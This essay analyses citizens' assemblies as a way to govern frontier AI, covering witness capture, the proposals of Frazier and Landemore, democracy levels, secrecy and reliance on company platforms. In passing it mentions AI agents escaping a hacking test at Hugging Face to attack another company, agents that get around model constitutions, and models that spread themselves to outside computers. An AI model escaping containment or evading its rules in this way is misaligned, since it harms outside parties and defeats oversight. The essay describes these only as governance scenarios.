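A good briefing can help an assembly without turning its members into specialists. If it raised each member's chance of being right from 45% to 55%, it would raise the majority's chance from 16% to 84%. The French convention gives some evidence that briefings change minds. When 65 members named their most important sources at the end, 92% mentioned the outside experts. But no one measured whether the members' answers became more accurate.

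Members of an assembly also don't make their mistakes independently, because they all hear the same speakers. Suppose a briefing is sound 80% of the time and misleading the other 20%, and each member is right with probability 0.7 after a sound briefing and 0.4 after a misleading one. An average member is then right 64% of the time. If members' mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 99.8% of the time. With a shared briefing, the majority is right only about 80% of the time, roughly as often as the briefing is sound, and adding a thousand members would hardly help.

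Members influence one another too. Early in the French convention, many supported a higher carbon tax if the money went to climate measures. Then a few members angrily interrupted a session with economists on the tax, and the convention never discussed it again. In the last session, 57% favoured a five-year moratorium on discussing an increase, and 28% were against. The members were also judging whether the tax was fair, so the result was not necessarily an error, though the economists might call it one. The jury theorem doesn't apply to questions without a correct answer. For those questions, the argument for an assembly is that its members share the public's range of values, which a panel of specialists may not.

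### Capture through the choice of witnesses

A company would struggle to win over an assembly's members directly, because nobody knows who they are until the draw and they have no career in government to protect afterwards. The organisers who choose the speakers would be easier to influence, since they are few and their names are known in advance. If the organisers' choices lowered each member's chance of being right from 55% to 45%, the majority's chance would fall from 84% to 16%.

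In France the prime minister named the two chairs of the governance committee, and they chose 13 of its other members. The committee invited the speakers, often without explaining why it had picked them, and did not always distinguish academics from advocates. It turned down or ignored some of the assembly members' requests for particular experts. Speakers with different views usually took turns and could not challenge each other's evidence. The committee organised the work around energy demand, which left nuclear power largely out of the discussion.

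Attac, a left-wing French campaign group, claims that the committee's implicit mission was to keep only proposals the president could accept, and that it largely failed. The assembly members' behaviour supports the second claim. They dropped the carbon tax, rejected the referendum on their technical measures that several organisers favoured, and called for a new crime of "ecocide", which the government hadn't asked for. Organisers would have found it hard to steer 150 people over nine months, though they might find it easier in an assembly that lasts only a weekend.

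Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre that organised the four-day Swiss assembly, gave its main introduction to AI. The members finished with a more favourable view of AI than they had at the start. One of their proposals asks for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL as an example. The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and there is no evidence that Salathé slanted anything. But people who have been misled don't usually know it, so the rating doesn't rule out bias. The members may also have wanted to fund universities from the start, since 57% of questionnaire respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, against 10% for technology companies.

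An assembly on frontier AI would have more trouble finding independent witnesses than one on climate, because many of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them. Excluding those people would deprive the assembly of some of the best information. It could hear them alongside critics chosen by someone else, let each side question the other, and let members call their own witnesses.

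Organisers could also put the same question to two assemblies with separately chosen witnesses. If each briefing were sound 80% of the time, as in the example above, the two would disagree in almost a third of cases, and the legislature would then know that the briefing might have decided the result. When they agreed, they would be wrong about 6% of the time, compared with 20% for a single assembly. Running two assemblies would roughly double the cost, which was €6.7 million for the French convention.

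## Proposals to give randomly chosen citizens power over AI rules

Citizens' assemblies have so far only advised, and governments have often rewritten or ignored their recommendations. Three proposals from 2026 would give people chosen by lottery a larger role in making AI rules. In one, they would choose the principles that AI models must follow to qualify for US government contracts. In another, they would decide the text of a global charter for AI. In the third, they would help set the pace at which companies develop more powerful models.

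### Choosing constitutions for federal contracts

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, starts from the constitutions that companies write for their models. In his view, whoever shapes a model's constitution shapes the model, and today that is a small number of private actors. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council, which would work as follows:

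1. A lottery picks 100 people who together represent the country. They spend three months learning about AI and then serve for two years.
2. AI companies, a few research organisations and members of the public submit constitutions. A submission from the public needs at least 100,000 electronic signatures.
3. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models, checks the submissions for missing parts and undue risks.
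4. The Council selects three constitutions but does not draft any.
5. For the next two years, a company that wants federal contracts has to train the models it sells to the government on one of the three.
6. If AI advances enough to make a constitution inadequate, CAISI can reconvene the Council and suggest amendments. The next Council may keep, amend or replace the constitutions it inherits.

A company could ignore the Council by giving up federal contracts. Frazier expects few to do so and thinks other large customers would come to prefer the same constitutions. But his proposal also lets companies offer models trained to different standards, so the public might keep using a chatbot whose principles citizens had not chosen.

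CAISI would have more influence than its supporting role suggests. It would probably compile and vet much of the members' training material. It would also assess the submissions, decide when to call the Council back and word the suggested amendments. If the only credible submissions came from AI companies, the Council would be choosing among the companies' drafts. The 100,000-signature route is the main protection against that.

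A constitution also covers only part of what safety rules deal with. It can tell a model to refuse to help with a biological weapon, but it can't make the developer report an accident, guard the model against theft or admit outside testers. Frazier would have lawmakers regulate outcomes and pay less attention to features such as a model's size. A principle about weapons will probably stay current longer than a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but somebody still has to keep updating the tests that show whether models obey it. Frazier's plan gives that work to CAISI.

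### From a mass consultation to a global assembly

Hélène Landemore asks a broader question than Frazier does. She wants the public to say what AI is for, what it should never do and who should govern it. She had made a similar case with the writer Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), which argued for giving randomly chosen citizens a role in governing AI. By August 2026 Landemore feared that a worldwide in-person process would take too long, and proposed three tiers that run at different speeds.

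| Tier | Who takes part | Who would run it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation through AI models | Possibly hundreds of millions of chatbot users | The companies that own the chatbots | A short interim draft within months |
| Online deliberation | People who talk to one another live, helped by AI facilitators | Companies at first, such as Meta | A fuller text that corrects the draft |
| Citizens' assemblies | Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, then a global assembly | Governments, with the United Nations convening the global assembly | A final text that can "ratify, amend or supersede" the earlier ones |

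Some evidence suggests that the faster tiers are feasible. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. In 2022 Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries, in small online groups, to discuss harassment in its virtual reality service. Some groups also want to organise the global assembly. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reported that one was being set up, though it would work on climate first. In July 2026 a campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI published recommendations for bringing citizens into the UN's next Global Dialogue.

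Starting with the fastest tier means there will be a draft even if the assemblies never meet. But by the time the global assembly gathers to amend the draft, companies may already have trained models on it, and governments may have quoted it in laws.

The final text would not be law. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She concedes that many countries violate the Declaration daily. Countries and companies that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to favourable deals on chips. The charter could influence the aims of AI rules, but it would give little help to a regulator choosing between thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

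### A witness for a slowdown

In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both said that the industry should pace its progress, Landemore and Tang (2026) argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that agreement among chief executives would not stop the race. They compared the situation to a *stag hunt*, a problem from game theory in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the rest then go hungry. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay will take the hare.

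Doubt about rivals can prevent a slowdown. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer gains 4 if everyone slows down, 3 if it alone races, 2 if it races along with others, and 0 if it slows down while somebody else races. If it thinks all its rivals will slow down with probability q, then slowing down is worth 4q and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Slowing down is better only if q is above two-thirds. If the developer has four rivals and thinks each will slow down with probability 0.9, it puts the chance that all four do so at 0.9⁴, or 66%. This is slightly below two-thirds, so it races. If it put each rival's probability at 0.95, the chance would be 81%, and it would slow down.

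Landemore and Tang conclude that AI developers need reassurance more than coercion. Reassurance requires a way to verify what rivals are doing and a witness every side believes. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do the verifying, but rival companies have little reason to trust them, and rival governments have less, because the companies being evaluated engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply. Landemore and Tang instead propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

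The argument depends on the payoff from racing alone. If it were 5 instead of 3, a developer would do better to race whatever its rivals did, and no witness could change that. President Trump seems to see AI this way. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (Eunews, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry also pushed back, warning against fearmongering. Even Dario Amodei, who called for the slowdown, would limit it to the length of America's lead over China.

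Landemore and Tang can reply that a lead is worth much less if it may ruin the winner too. I find that persuasive, but it makes scientific evidence of danger at least as important as the assembly, because governments have to believe in the danger before reassurance about their rivals matters to them. Independence from governments would also leave the assembly without its own inspectors, so it would know only what companies and states allowed evaluators to tell it.

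### How much authority each proposal transfers

Advocates often describe very different arrangements as "democratic". To tell them apart, *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Democracy Levels framework. It grades how far an authority that used to decide alone, such as a company or a regulator, has handed a decision to a democratic process. The examples below apply its levels to a compute threshold.

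| Level | What citizens do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A regulator sets the threshold |
| 1 | Inform the decision | An assembly recommends "a lower threshold", and the regulator decides what that means |
| 2 | Write a complete decision, which the authority can amend or veto only by a procedure fixed in advance | The assembly's figure of 10²⁵ applies unless the regulator vetoes it |
| 3 | Make a binding decision | The figure applies, provided it is feasible and lawful |
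| 4 | Make binding decisions whenever a set condition is met | The assembly must meet each time algorithms have become three times more efficient |
| 5 | Also decide when and how such processes take place | Citizens can change the condition for meeting |

Ovadya and colleagues put Anthropic's 2023 experiment with public principles at about level 1. Meta's Oversight Board, a panel that rules on disputed social media posts, reaches level 4 for individual posts, although it was not designed to represent the public. The levels measure only how much power a body has. Ovadya and colleagues assess separately whether its members are representative, well informed and hard to manipulate, and warn that a higher level can be risky if the members lack these qualities.

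Frazier's Council would be at level 3 for federal contracts, and close to level 4 because a new Council takes over every two years. It would be at level 0 for companies that don't sell to the government. It might also have trouble keeping level 3, because a lottery would choose its members, and the US Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint officials who exercise significant federal power. The secretary of commerce could formally adopt the Council's choices, but the secretary would then hold the revision power, and the Council would be at level 2 at most.

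Landemore's global assembly would make the final decision on the charter, but the charter would only inform companies and governments, which is level 1. A company could raise that to level 3 for its own models by promising in advance to train them on whatever the assembly approved.

The level of Landemore and Tang's assembly would depend on what companies and governments had promised. If it only publicly confirmed that developers were keeping to an agreed pace, the developers would still hold the power. To set the pace itself, it would need level 3 at every leading developer in the United States and China, and no existing authority could grant that.

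### Which tasks suit citizens

A blog post from August 2026, *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, divides AI governance into four tasks and recommends assemblies for two of them. The July break-in at Hugging Face illustrates the split:

- *Setting values.* Before any incident, citizens could have decided how much danger to outsiders is acceptable when a company tests its agents' hacking skills. An assembly suits this task, which needs careful thought about what society wants and little speed.
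- *Diagnosing the incident.* Engineers had to work out from the logs how the agents got out. An assembly would be too slow and know too little, and sharing the details widely might help the next attacker.
- *Choosing the emergency response.* Somebody had to decide quickly what to shut down. Citizens could only have set limits on that decision in advance.
- *Reviewing conduct afterwards.* Months later, citizens could judge whether the company and the authorities had behaved acceptably. An assembly suits this task too.

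Frazier's plan fits this split well, since the Council chooses among values and CAISI does the diagnosis, but the Council does not review anyone's conduct. Landemore's tiers are almost entirely about values. Landemore and Tang's assembly would do something like continuous review, although whether a company is keeping to a safe pace is partly a technical question.

Revising a compute threshold doesn't fit neatly into any of the four tasks, because it needs both a value judgement and a technical estimate. If an assembly chose the number itself and met every two years, the compute needed for a given ability would fall to an eighth of its earlier level between meetings, at the rate Epoch AI estimates. If the assembly instead gave officials a vaguer instruction, it would leave most of the value judgement to them.

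Members could judge concrete cases instead of choosing a numerical threshold. Organisers might describe ten models, from one that helps a student understand a pathogen to one that can guide an amateur through making it, and ask which should need outside testing before release. Experts would then set a threshold that covers the models the members picked. As algorithms improved, they could lower it without calling another assembly. The members' judgement would stay current longer than a number because it concerns abilities, but experts would still have to decide which case a new model most resembles.

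### Can an assembly act fast enough?

The French convention took nine months, whereas companies can revise their own rules within weeks. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* presents this as partly a benefit, since deliberation may slow things down just enough for decisions to be legitimate and safe. That works if development waits for the decision. But if companies keep releasing models while the assembly deliberates, the old rule applies to all those models, and the delay favours whoever benefits from that rule.

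A standing body is a better answer than a new assembly for each revision. Suppose CAISI finds on 1 March that a new kind of agent can get around all three of the constitutions written by Frazier's Council. A new assembly would need a lottery and a three-month briefing before it could begin. The Council would already have trained members, so it might vote on an amendment by the end of the month. If the amendment passed, companies would have to retrain their models.

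An assembly can set limits in advance to deal with emergencies that leave no time for a vote. For example, it could let an official suspend a model for up to 45 days if two separate teams of testers confirmed that the model could spread to outside computers by itself. The official would then have to justify the suspension to the assembly within two months.

These arrangements have several weaknesses:

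- An assembly can't set limits for a danger that nobody has described to it. One briefed in 2023 might have planned for chatbots that give dangerous advice, and not for agents that leave a test and attack another company. Broader wording would cover more cases, but it would hand the judgement back to the official.
- Somebody has to decide whether the condition for acting has been met. The testers would have that power, and they may come from the industry.
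- Reviewing a decision afterwards achieves little if the harm is irreversible.
- Standing members are easier to lobby, because companies would have two years to work on them.
- Few people can serve for that long. The Swiss assembly on AI attracted few volunteers even for four days. A two-year term would probably put off many more, and those who accepted might be unusually interested in AI or unusually free.

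For its most important votes, the Council could draw a fresh jury from a reserve of people who had already taken the training. The jurors would be harder to lobby, but keeping the reserve's knowledge up to date would cost money.

### The mandate of elected legislatures

Voters do not elect the members of an assembly and cannot vote them out for backing a reckless rule, as they can a legislator. A Council member who backs one serves out the term and leaves.

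Landemore and Terry Bouricius, a former Vermont legislator, reply that elections reward the wrong things. According to Qubit's *Létezik demokrácia választás nélkül?* (2026), a Hungarian article about their appearance on the Freakonomics podcast, they argue that candidates need money, connections and free time, and that frightening voters is often more effective than informing them. They add that a single vote almost never decides an election, so most people have little reason to study policy in detail, which is surely true of policy on compute thresholds. But the faults of elections are not evidence that people would accept orders from a body chosen by lottery, and the French surveys give some reason to doubt that they would.

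The objection is weaker when the assembly would replace a company instead of a legislature. Austin (2026) points out in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that US AI policy is taking shape in private meetings, with no legislative choice or public vote. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also building a standards body modelled on the brokerage industry's self-regulator, but without a government agency overseeing it. The people who write today's model constitutions were not elected, so Frazier's Council would not be taking that task from elected officials. An assembly that could overturn a statute would need a much stronger justification.

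Hendrix found that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down, but the Trump administration has rejected a slowdown. These answers don't settle what a rule should say. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polling gives only a broad indication of how people may judge different proposals. A citizens’ assembly could report what people would accept after hearing the drawbacks of a slowdown.

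The element of chance in selecting a council is another reason to give a legislature the final say. Suppose the public splits 55 to 45 on a question, and a purely random council of 101 people votes on it with no member changing their mind. The minority's view would win about 16% of the time, and two successive councils would reach opposite results about 27% of the time. When that happened, companies would face a rule that was reversed after two years even though public opinion had not changed.

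A level 2 arrangement would give elected politicians that final say but make them use it openly. Congress has used a similar process to close military bases. An independent commission listed the bases to close, and once the president had approved the list, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting the whole list. If an assembly's AI rules took effect in the same way, legislators could block them but could not quietly rewrite them, as the French government rewrote the climate proposals.

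A lottery would also have made the takeover of the US vaccine committee much harder, because an official who dismissed a randomly chosen council would get another random one. Given the figures above, an official with the minority view would need about four draws for an even chance of getting a majority that agreed, and the repeated dismissals would be obvious to the public.

### Secrecy

Some evidence about dangerous models is itself dangerous, such as a test report that shows which questions got a model to give useful instructions for a weapon. A leak becomes more likely as more people see the evidence. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking it, on purpose or by accident, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% for a panel of ten and 63% for a council of 100.

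Members rarely need secret technical details to choose values. They can decide whether a model that would help an amateur make a deadly virus should be on sale without knowing which virus or which steps. American courts handle a similar problem in espionage trials, where a judge can let prosecutors give the jury a summary in place of a classified document. But whoever writes the summary can slant it, and members can't compare it with the original. A few members, chosen by a second lottery, could get security clearance and check the summary for the rest.

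Reviewing an incident is harder, because the logs that show who knew what may also show how the attack worked. Waiting to disclose them until engineers have fixed the weakness is safer but delays the verdict. An international assembly would have even more difficulty, since neither the US nor the Chinese government is likely to show its test results to the other country's citizens.

### Reliance on company platforms

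Landemore's fastest tier depends on the companies whose conduct is in question. OpenAI, Google and Meta each report around a billion monthly users, and no government can reach that many people. She admits that the users are not representative, and a huge sample doesn't correct that. Suppose one person in eight uses chatbots, and 70% of users but only 40% of everyone else want AI to develop faster. The share of the whole population that wants this is then about 44%, but a consultation of users would give a figure of 70%, however many took part.

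The AI models that summarise the answers may add their own bias. Landemore cites a comparison by The Economist of 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, which found that the models' values were often more extreme than those of the average respondent in the 88 countries surveyed. She suggests having several models debate, so that outsiders can examine a record of their disagreements, but acknowledges that a few companies would still control them all. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026), the same firm trains the model, owns the infrastructure and changes the terms of use by itself. Such a firm could therefore also change or end a consultation.

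Ovadya and colleagues still think that companies are a good place to begin, because they know the technology best and can act before regulators do. Two of the paper's authors work at Meta. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* notes that AI companies have funded research on sortition and deliberation, and calls for a broader agenda. OpenAI's record partly supports the sceptics. In 2023 it paid ten teams to develop ways of gathering public input, but Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that the programme never came close to what the company's reach could support.

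A public body could run the consultation instead. Gardels, in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, points to Engaged California, a state office's platform on which residents deliberate about AI's effects on work. A state office can't question a billion people in a week, but it can invite a representative sample, including people who never use a chatbot, and publish their answers even against an AI company's wishes.
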